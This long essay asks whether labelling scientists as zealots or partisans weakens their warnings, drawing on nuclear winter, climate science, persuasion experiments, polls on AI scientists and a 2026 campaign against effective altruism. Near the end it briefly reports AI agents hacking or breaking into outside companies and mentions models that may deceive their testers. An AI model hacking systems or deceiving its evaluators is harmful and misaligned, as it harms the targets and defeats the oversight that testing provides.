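Such labels probably weakened both warnings, though other things did more damage. American officials could dismiss nuclear winter as disarmament politics because the theory's best-known proponent, the astronomer Carl Sagan, campaigned for disarmament. But the end of the Cold War probably did more to make them lose interest. Opponents of climate policy have called climate scientists alarmists and zealots for decades. Over the same period, Republican voters came to doubt the scientists' warnings far more than Democrats did, but party politics and the cost of cutting emissions seem to explain more of that gap than the labels do.

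### A scientific paper with a publicity campaign

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the whole planet. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the heat would carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the air. There it could block sunlight for months or years, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the first full calculation of how cold it might get. Their main scenario was a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024). In that scenario, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days.

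The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper. On 30 October 1983 Sagan described the theory in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* recounts that on Halloween he told scientists and reporters in Washington he wished it were only a ghost story. The paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Sagan was not a major contributor to the science. His colleagues needed a famous ally, partly because three of them worked at a NASA centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration.

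The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022) that the group announced its results with the explicit aim of promoting arms control. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan proposed cutting the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. He put that level somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, when the superpowers had tens of thousands. So the charge of a political motive was partly true. Sagan could answer that he wanted disarmament because of dangers like nuclear winter, but he had opposed the arms race before anyone did the calculation, so nuclear winter can't have been his only reason.

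### Seitz's attack and the milder estimates

In the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) called nuclear winter a "secular apocalypse" that met the peace movement's need for something new to dramatise the horrors of war. He reported that the theory's promoters spent more on video and advertising than on the science in the 1984 fiscal year, and that a public relations firm received an $80,000 retainer before scientists had begun to review the theory.

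He also raised good objections to the model. It treated Earth as a dry, featureless ball with no oceans, winds or nights, and assumed that a thick cloud of soot was already in place. The paper left out the details that other scientists needed to check it, and referred them to a document "in preparation". His comparison of the model's assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads was weaker, because a model's inputs don't all have to be exactly right. If a war produced less smoke than the group assumed, there would still be some cooling, and some of the errors could make the cooling worse.

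Some of the critics were not hawks. George Rathjens of MIT, who chaired the arms control group Council for a Livable World, considered nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Seitz took his harshest phrase, a "notorious lack of scientific integrity", almost word for word from a piece in *Nature* by the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel. Emanuel later became one of the best-known scientists warning about global warming.

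Seitz was partly right on the substance too. That June, Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, had judged the chance of the original global apocalypse to be vanishingly small. Models that included geography and weather produced much less cooling. Schneider told a meeting that after a severe war, July temperatures in the central United States might stay above 50°F (10°C). Seitz declared the theory dead and compared the new forecasts with the cooler months in Palm Beach. But a July that cold would ruin a maize harvest, and Weart describes the outcome Thompson and Schneider expected as a ruinous "nuclear fall".

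Suspicion of Sagan's motives was a good reason to check his group's numbers, but researchers found out how far off they were only by using better models. One of those researchers, Schneider, had himself suggested in 1979 that dust from an asteroid could chill the planet.

Some critics of the nuclear winter theory also seem to have kept quiet for fear of being labeled. Seitz quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in early 1984 thought the paper atrocious but despaired of correcting the public's view: "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" If other physicists felt the same, the theory looked more secure in its first year than it was.

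### The effect on nuclear policy

The Defense Department paid for much of the research on nuclear winter "quietly and with integrity", according to *Lawrence Badash's "A Nuclear Winter's Tale"* (2009), a summary of his history of the dispute. Despite the theory's critics, the Reagan administration came to accept that the effect was real. It then argued that its arms build-up, including a planned missile shield called the Strategic Defense Initiative, would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter.

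The officials believed the warning but rejected the remedy because they already had one they preferred, which is a different failure from the one the four-step chain describes. Sagan's reputation may have made his advice on warheads easier to ignore, but they were unlikely to have accepted it from anyone else.

Officials were also wary of the Soviet government's enthusiasm for the idea. It officially treated nuclear winter as proven. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985), a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, examined how the Soviets used the idea. Goure told Congress that the only policy lesson Soviet sources drew was that the United States should agree to Soviet arms control proposals. He also said he saw no sign of any change in Soviet military doctrine. If he was right, the Soviet endorsement was little evidence for or against nuclear winter.

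Arsenals shrank enormously afterwards. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) say in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that the prospect of nuclear winter helped motivate Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the arms race. In 1988 Gorbachev mentioned Sagan to Reagan as an influence. But that compliment, made at a summit, is weak evidence of what moved either leader, and Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory significantly affected the cuts.

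Scouras and colleagues say governments lost interest in nuclear winter mainly because the Cold War ended. They add that nobody could agree on a practical remedy, that the science stayed uncertain, and that the politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore it. But by their own count, research had already fallen to one or two papers a year by 1987, when the Cold War was still going on. Research may have declined because researchers thought they had answered the main question. Malone wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to a science newspaper, that a study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had resolved the issue in 1985.

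### What scientists now expect

Research resumed in 2007, mostly on a possible war between India and Pakistan. Robock and colleagues write that such a war could put 5 million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere, cut world production of the four main crops by about 12 percent in the first year, and threaten one to two billion people with famine. They estimate that about six billion people would starve after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that the war produces 150 million tonnes of smoke, that international trade stops, and that each country feeds only as many people as it can feed properly.

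The main disagreement is about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, used the same India–Pakistan scenario and climate model as an earlier study that had predicted up to 1.6°C of global cooling. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, mainly because they assumed less fuel in the cities and no firestorm to lift the smoke. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, did no modelling and did not settle the dispute. Its committee identified fires and their smoke as one of the largest sources of uncertainty, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have.

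The argument about motive has also resumed. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) says that scientists at the weapons laboratories imply their university colleagues are political while ignoring what their own employers gain from an aggressive nuclear posture. Both sides do have interests. Foundations and groups concerned with disarmament, including Coefficient Giving, the large AI safety donor, have paid for much of the recent university research. But when scientists at a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, ran the India–Pakistan scenario in 2020, they found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, so a prediction based on their employer's interests would have been wrong.

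### From nuclear winter to global warming

Some people who disputed nuclear winter later disputed global warming. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers who supported Reagan's missile shield founded the George C. Marshall Institute. Smithsonian magazine reports that the institute pressed news outlets to "balance" criticism of the shield with praise, and later used the same tactics on climate change. Lepore (2017) argues in *The Autumn of the Atom* that opponents of climate science reused arguments and institutions from the campaign against nuclear winter.

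The novelist Michael Crichton linked the two subjects in a January 2003 lecture at Caltech, where he presented nuclear winter as an earlier case of politics passing for science. That September he told the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco that environmentalism was "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He compared its beliefs to Christian ones: an unspoiled Eden, a fall into pollution, a coming judgement day, and salvation through sustainability. Andreessen made much the same comparison about AI safety twenty years later. Crichton also wanted a new body to check environmental research as strictly as regulators check drug trials. This proposal was better than his comparison, because a climate scientist could support it without agreeing that environmentalism is a religion.

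Among the other common labels, "alarmist" implies exaggeration, which anyone can check by comparing old forecasts with later temperatures. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this in 2019 for 17 projections from 1970 onwards. Fourteen were consistent with the warming that followed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. "Watermelon", meaning green on the outside and red on the inside, implies that an environmentalist is secretly a socialist. Temperature records can't test this, and it could be true of someone whose forecasts are excellent.

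### The stolen emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In the most quoted one, from 1999, Phil Jones, the unit's director at the time of the theft, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperature estimates from tree rings, which stopped matching thermometers after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later estimates on a graph with thermometer readings. Critics misread the email as an admission that the world was cooling.

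Several British and American inquiries found no evidence that the scientists had fabricated results. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that nobody should doubt their "rigour and honesty". But it criticised them for not being open enough about their data and called Jones's graph misleading because he hadn't explained what he had done. Another panel was surprised that a group so dependent on statistics had worked so little with professional statisticians.

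A determined sceptic could dismiss both of these reviews because the university had commissioned them. It was harder to dismiss Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had criticised climate research. His team took money from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who also funded opponents of climate policy. In 2011 Muller announced that his reconstruction of land temperatures closely matched the existing ones.

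### How the parties moved apart

Pollsters have asked Americans about global warming since the 1980s, though not always with the same question. The table groups results from identical questions, so the figures within each group are comparable.

| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: the effects have already begun | 1997 | about half | about half |
| | 2008 | about three in four | about four in ten |
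| Pew: there is solid evidence of warming | January 2007 | 86% | 62% |
| | October 2009 | 75% | 35% |
| | October 2012 | 85% | 48% |
| Pew: climate change is a major threat | 2013 | 58% | 22% |
| | 2022 | 78% | 23% |

In 2025, a record 48 percent of Americans told Gallup that global warming would seriously threaten them in their lifetime. Democrats were still far more likely than Republicans to say so.

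The stolen emails can't have caused the sharp fall in Republican belief between 2007 and 2009, because Pew finished its survey in October 2009, the month before the emails became public. Belief then partly recovered over the next three years, even though critics still often brought the emails up. Researchers at Yale found that the affair did reduce trust in climate scientists, but mainly among people who were conservative or strongly individualist.

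Between 2007 and 2009, the economy also fell into a deep recession, Barack Obama became president, and the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, with only eight Republican votes. The sociologist Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and the state of the economy affected public concern much more than extreme weather did. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later examined decades of news coverage and found that Republican voters seemed to react against the Democratic politicians who often appeared in it. If so, a Democrat's sincere support for climate scientists could hurt the scientists' standing among Republicans more than an opponent calling them a cult.

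As part of industry's own campaign, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan in 1998 that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The campaign mainly attacked the evidence and did not depend on labelling anyone a zealot.

Opposition to the remedy came even earlier. In July 1997, when voters in both parties gave pollsters nearly the same answers about global warming, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Senators of both parties could believe the warning and still reject the restrictions, as Reagan's officials did with nuclear winter. Laboratory experiments suggest that some people go further and doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy.

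Britain is a useful comparison because its public heard the same labels and the stolen emails came from a British university. Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against it, and the leaders of both main parties kept supporting it after the emails appeared. No Conservative leader promised to repeal it until October 2025. Energy costs and much else differ between the two countries, but the comparison suggests that labels do limited damage while party leaders agree.

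Polls cannot show how much of the American divide the labels caused, because politicians, think tanks and columnists used them throughout the period, usually alongside complaints about cost and evidence. The labels most likely affected people who had already taken a side. Someone who thinks of climate scientists as "watermelons" has a reason to ignore every study they publish. The labels also don't explain why the gap grew after 2013, when Republicans' answers barely changed and Democrats became more worried.

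### Scientists who keep quiet

A label can also weaken a warning by making scientists less willing to give it. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists and science communicators, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, about whether they should campaign for climate policies. The interviews took place in 2018, before the recent wave of civil disobedience by scientists.

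Many of the scientists feared seeming biased, and some thought that suspicion of bias alone could derail a career. They worried most about the opinion of other scientists, who judge their papers and decide whether to support them. One recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing him and his colleagues, without naming them, of wanting "exposure and fame". Some younger scientists planned to wait until they had a reputation before speaking out. Outsiders had accused other scientists of inventing climate change to further their careers.

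Silence didn't always protect scientists from seeming partisan. One interviewee said people had taken his silence as support for the other side. Others compared a scientist who says nothing about a known danger to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient they have cancer. Several saw the accusation of bias as a tactic for discrediting scientists without answering their arguments.

The interviewees' fear of losing the public's trust may be exaggerated. Messling and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scientists could advocate cuts in carbon dioxide without losing credibility, though advocating new nuclear power plants might be an exception. The fear of how colleagues would react is harder to dismiss, because those studies didn't test it. The results can't show how common either fear is, because some interviewees were recruited through others.

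If cautious scientists stay quiet, the public hears disproportionately from the least cautious, who are the easiest to call alarmists. Some scientists respond to such labels by understating the danger. Smithsonian magazine cites the climate scientist Michael Mann, who writes that attacks have led colleagues to emphasise best-case scenarios. A legislator who relied on those colleagues would underestimate the risk, even without believing the label.

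### Why restrictions followed some warnings and not others

How much people would have to change probably matters most. By 1972 American farmers had already given up most of their DDT, and the rules on gene splicing mainly delayed work in a few laboratories. Limiting climate change means replacing the fuels that supply most of the world's energy, and Sagan asked two hostile superpowers to give up nearly all their warheads. The ozone layer is a good test of this explanation, because the damage was invisible and the chemical industry at first resisted the warning. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals responsible, Reagan's government signed a treaty to restrict them in 1987, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. On this reasoning, a proposal to test AI models before release has much better prospects than a proposal to halt AI development, whatever people call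 the researchers who make it.

Party alignment hurt climate policy in particular. By contrast, Nixon's Republican administration banned DDT, and gene splicing never became a partisan issue. But the effects of cost and party are hard to separate, because an expensive remedy gives industries and regions a reason to seek a party's support.

A long dispute also gives opponents more chances to win. NIH took two years to write its rules on gene splicing, so a single administration could almost complete them. Climate scientists have been warning Congress since the 1980s, and each new government can undo what the last one did. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back much of it. The length of a dispute alone doesn't explain why warnings fail, though, because the public argument over nuclear winter lasted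 only a few years.

Visible harm helped Carson, whose readers could find dead birds on their own lawns. Sagan had no visible harm to point to, and described nuclear war as "an experiment that can be performed once, at most". The closest thing to a test came in 1991, when hundreds of oil wells burned in Kuwait. Badash notes that the fires did not produce a full-blown nuclear winter effect, which hurt the theory's reputation, although oil fires in a desert are a poor test of what burning cities would do. Climate change has become easier to see with each decade of fires and heatwaves, yet the share of Republicans who call it a major threat rose by one percentage point between 2013 and 2022.

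## What do experiments show about attacks on a scientist's motives?

Attacks on a scientist's motives can make people doubt a claim as much as attacks on the evidence do, at least when the subject is new to them. It is less clear whether these attacks also make people reject a safeguard, because most experiments measure only belief in the claim or trust in the speaker. Most of the experiments concern medicine, pollution or the climate, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

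### Six ways to attack a scientist

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test. The team ran the experiment with 439 students at five American colleges and universities, then repeated it with 199 adults aged 23 to 83. Each participant read 24 scientific claims, 12 of which were included only to disguise the study's purpose. Each of the other 12 came from a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The team invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that hardly any participants would already have an opinion.

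Six of the 12 claims stood alone. A one-sentence attack followed each of the other six, and each participant saw every kind of attack once. For the foot powder, the attacks were:

- Flawed evidence: the study had no control group.
- Fraud in the same study: an ethics committee found that Martinez had fabricated some of the foot powder data.
- Fraud in an earlier paper: the committee found fabricated data in his previous work.
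- Conflict of interest: the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years.
- Poor education: his degree came from a university with very low standards.
- Sloppiness: many researchers in his field considered him a sloppy researcher.

Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". They were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the researcher. The table shows how far support fell, in points, below the average for the same claim without an attack.

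| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fraud in the same study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fraud in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor education | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppiness | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The attacks involving bad evidence, fraud or money had moderate effects, of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The effects of alleging poor education or sloppiness were too small to distinguish from zero. Alleging a consultancy fee did about as much damage as alleging a missing control group, although Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do more damage than purely personal ones.

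This response may be reasonable, since the participants had only the scientist's word as evidence. They also don't seem to have overreacted. For one claim, the average rating without an attack was 3.03, where 1 is the most favourable. Adding 0.6 points would bring it to about 3.6, almost exactly the middle of the scale. On average, then, people stopped believing the claim but didn't come to believe the opposite. This roughly matches the earlier calculation of how a listener should treat a committed believer.

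Calling researchers a "cult" suggests that they are sincere but reason badly, which makes it similar to the attacks on competence, and those had little effect. Calling them a "front for business interests" is much closer to the conflict-of-interest attack. On this evidence, David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture should damage a warning about AI more than Marc Andreessen's comparison with an apocalyptic sect. But the attacks on competence were mild. Colleagues' low opinion of Martinez is hearsay, whereas the finding of fraud came from an official committee. "Cult" also implies fixed belief as well as carelessness.

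The experiment tests only the third step of the chain. The questionnaire gave participants the damaging fact, so they didn't have to infer a motive, and nobody asked them whether the government should regulate foot powder. Barnes and colleagues do note that in their earlier work, ratings of this kind predicted which prescription drug people chose, so the loss of belief may affect decisions, though in real disputes the scientist can reply.

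Specialists may react differently. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did, possibly because the respondents were scientists. If that is the reason, an attack on motives would have less influence on a regulator's technical advisers than on the public.

### Speakers who defy expectations

A motive is most suspicious when it predicts exactly what the speaker says. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this idea in an experiment they published in 1978, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river permanently.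 A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The experimenters varied his past associations (industry or environmental groups) and his audience (company workers, or environmentalists and people in the tourist trade).

Participants thought the lawyer was sincere but biased when he had an environmentalist past, and insincere when he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear. In both cases he was less persuasive than when his past or his audience gave him a reason to say the opposite.

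Calling AI safety researchers a cult encourages people to suspect that they are biased, and calling them a business front encourages people to suspect that they are insincere. The experiment suggests that either suspicion can weaken a claim. People may overlook a scientist's poor degree, but not a commitment that would be enough to explain why the scientist made the claim.

But Eagly and her colleagues compared speakers who confirmed expectations with speakers who defied them, so the difference could come from a bonus for surprising people rather than a penalty for being predictable. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that helps separate these explanations because it included a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. The predictable speaker was slightly less credible than that speaker but just as persuasive.

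If the same is true of AI, revealing that a researcher belongs to the effective altruism movement may do little to reduce the credibility of the warning. The researcher would mainly lose the extra credibility that people give to a warning from an unexpected source. Barnes and colleagues did find a penalty compared with giving no information about the scientist, but it was for money and fraud, not beliefs.

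### Scientists who recommend policies

AI safety researchers often call for laws, and campaigning might itself suggest a political motive. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this concern in a 2014 experiment with 1,235 Americans, published in 2017. According to Jacobs in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts. The most neutral post reported only that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Others described the risks, weighed two policies or called for unspecified action. The last two endorsed a specific policy, either limits on power plant emissions or new nuclear power plants.

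Only the nuclear post made Wilson less credible, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Most of the posts had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists as a group. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a member of the team writes that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so keeping quiet would not have gained their trust. But participants considered all the posts more scientific than political, so an openly partisan post might have hurt his credibility more.

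A later experiment, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), used the same fictional scientist to test more topics. It showed 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article in which Wilson discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand-washing, and a third added a controversial one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots.

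Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Calling for restrictions on building near the coast, the controversial proposal on severe weather, raised it by 0.26 points. The mild proposals on severe weather and climate change each raised it by just under 0.3 points. The other four comparisons showed no clear difference. Recommending a policy therefore doesn't generally seem to damage a scientist's credibility, though recommending an intrusive one can.

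Beall and colleagues also asked why participants thought Wilson had written the article. Participants found him considerably more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and slightly less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself. Whether they thought his political views had motivated him made no difference to his credibility on any of the four topics, which seems to be good news for researchers accused of ideology.

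This result may be less reassuring than it looks, because the analysis held the other motives constant. If a political label makes people doubt that a scientist wants to serve the public, the analysis would count that damage under public service, not politics. The flu article gives some reason to suspect this. When Wilson called for compulsory shots, participants rated his political motives about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and his desire to serve the public more than a third of a point lower. The researchers also couldn't assign motives at random, so people who already found Wilson credible may have assumed the best about his motives.

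Both experiments test the second step of the chain, in which people infer a motive, and part of the third. People can trust a speaker without believing the speaker's claim. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist, told Eos that whether a credible scientist changes people's attitudes is a different question.

### A journal's political endorsement

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 Americans. Half read about the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and there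 was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

Participants could then ask for an article about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had read about the design asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. These requests are better evidence than a rating because the Delta variant was spreading, so people had a practical reason to want good information.

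The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, a much smaller drop than for the journal itself. Zhang also showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. The endorsement had no detectable effect on whether Trump supporters believed in human-caused climate change.

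This seems to conflict with the foot powder result, probably because people's prior opinions differed. Nobody had an opinion about the powder, so people had only the scientist's reputation to judge by, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about climate change years before. AI is somewhere in between, since many people now have a view on whether it is dangerous, but few have one on whether a particular model can deceive its testers. An attack on researchers' motives would probably do more harm to a technical claim like that than to the general idea that AI needs watching.

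Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. That suggests people were responding to new information. If so, a label should most affect people who had assumed AI safety researchers were neutral, and have much less effect on those who have heard it many times. Zhang didn't test how long the loss of trust lasted.

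An endorsement is also stronger evidence of bias than a label. *Nature* made its endorsement in its own editorial, so nobody could dispute that it had taken a side. Listeners can discount a label because it comes from an opponent.

### Disliking the activist

In 2013, Nadia Bashir and colleagues came closer to the last step of the chain by asking people what they would do. In a preliminary study, 228 Americans described typical feminists and environmentalists in overwhelmingly negative terms. "Tree-hugger" and "hippie" were among the most common descriptions of environmentalists. In the main environmental experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*, 140 Americans read an article about climate change and the need to live sustainably. A third learned that the writer held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, another third learned that he organised social events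 to raise money for environmental groups, and the rest read nothing about activism.

People who thought the writer held rallies were less motivated to recycle or take other green steps than people in the other two groups. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a similar result among students who read an article by a feminist. In both experiments, the analysis suggested that negative stereotypes explained at least some of the drop. In the environmental experiment, participants also didn't want to associate with a person like the writer.

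A label could bypass the chain this way, because a reader could accept everything in the article and still not want to resemble the person who wrote it. But each group had fewer than 50 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also reported only what they intended to do.

The result may apply to some AI safeguards and not others. Recycling is a visible personal habit, so it can mark someone as an environmentalist. A law that makes AI companies test their models requires nothing of most voters, and benefiting from it does not mark them as rationalists. Someone who thinks of AI safety researchers as a cult might refuse to join their protest or take a job with them, yet still vote for the law. Engineers deciding whether to adopt a safety practice are more like Bashir's participants, especially if their colleagues associate the practice with effective altruism.

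### Disliking the remedy

Doubt can begin with the safeguard as well as with the messenger, where the four-step chain assumes it begins. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay ran four studies, three of them about the environment, of people who doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The results of the studies suggested that Republicans were more sceptical of environmental science partly because the best-known solutions conflicted with their values.

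The fourth study found the same tendency among people who support gun control. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that liberals were much more concerned about violent intruders when told that gun control would reduce such violence than when told it would increase it. This is a mistake in reasoning, because how often criminals break into homes doesn't depend on which policy would stop them. But a person can make this mistake without holding any opinion about the researchers.

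Dislike of a remedy may also affect how people see the person who proposes it. Participants thought worse of Wilson's motives when he called for compulsory flu shots, and because Beall and colleagues assigned the proposals at random, the difference can be attributed to the proposal. In AI, someone might likewise resent a restriction first and then conclude that only zealots could have written it. Opposition to the safeguard would then lead to the label rather than result from it. Pete Hegseth's joke about "defective altruism" could be an example, since Anthropic had already resisted his department's contract terms, though officials may have disliked effective altruism before that. A survey showing that people who distrust AI safety researchers also oppose safeguards therefore can't establish which attitude came first.

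Large recent tests give some reason to expect that changing how advocates present a problem will have only modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate three highly cited strategies for persuading people about climate change with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. Describing a safeguard in free-market terms would probably not dramatically increase conservatives' support for it.

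### How Americans see AI scientists

The damage an attack on motives can do also depends on how much people already trust scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists' competence at 4.02, but their integrity at 3.58 and good intentions at 3.55.

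Only 11 percent of respondents thought most scientists were dishonest. Another 31 percent chose the middle of the scale, and an attack on motives might sway some of them. Advocacy seems to be less of a problem than many scientists fear. Only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, which fits the results of Kotcher's experiment.

Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general. For AI, the best comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked a national panel of American adults the same questions about different kinds of scientist. The table shows some results from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means more worry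 about them.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives on the full scale | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans considered AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. That could make the public more receptive to accusations about AI scientists' motives, the kind of accusation that worked in the foot powder experiment. But most people probably took "AI scientists" to mean those who build AI, not those who warn about it. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, so distrust of them may increase support for safety rules, as distrust of company leaders seems to.

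Political ideology made little difference to views of AI scientists, explaining 2 percent of the variation in February 2025, down from 7 percent a year earlier. It explained 17 percent of the variation in views of scientists in general, and 31 percent for climate scientists in 2023. Years of argument about "doomers" had evidently not divided the public over AI scientists as much as it was divided over climate scientists. That might change, because the survey came before the Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism in 2026, and Zhang's results suggest that trust falls furthest among people who didn't expect a source to take sides.

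Walter and colleagues also asked whether the federal government should fund each kind of research. Respondents' views of the scientists, together with political ideology, explained 61 percent of the variation in support for funding climate science and 46 percent for science in general, but only 20 percent for AI. Funding research isn't a safeguard, and these correlations can't show what would happen if trust fell. But if support for safeguards follows the same pattern, a label that made people think worse of AI scientists would change fewer minds about policy than a similar label for climate scientists would.

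## Did the 2026 campaign against effective altruism change American opinion on AI safeguards?

There is little sign that the campaign changed American opinion on AI safeguards, at least in its first few weeks. In mid-September 2026, President Trump called fear of AI a hoax, and his officials attacked effective altruism by name. At the end of the month, 86 percent of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slowed development. Support that high rules out a collapse, but not a small decline or a larger one among Republicans alone. News that month of a widely read resignation and several break-ins by AI agents probably increased support.

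### From a resignation to a slogan

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic because he feared that the AI companies' work would end up killing everyone. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He gave up equity that was due to vest two months later. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. According to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), more than 100 million people read his post within a day, though social media counts usually record views rather than separate readers.

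Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, at first believed the usual version of the story, in which a programmer reexamines his work and is horrified. He changed his mind after his son looked into the details. He now says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before either company hired him, and that effective altruists helped him choose the timing and spread the news. He still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

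If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because someone who already expected catastrophe when they joined the company may not have seen anything alarming inside. But a person who gets help with publicity can still be sincere.

Within days, the heads of competing companies were also asking for a slowdown. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who spoke up after AI agents hacked outside companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was giving similar warnings.

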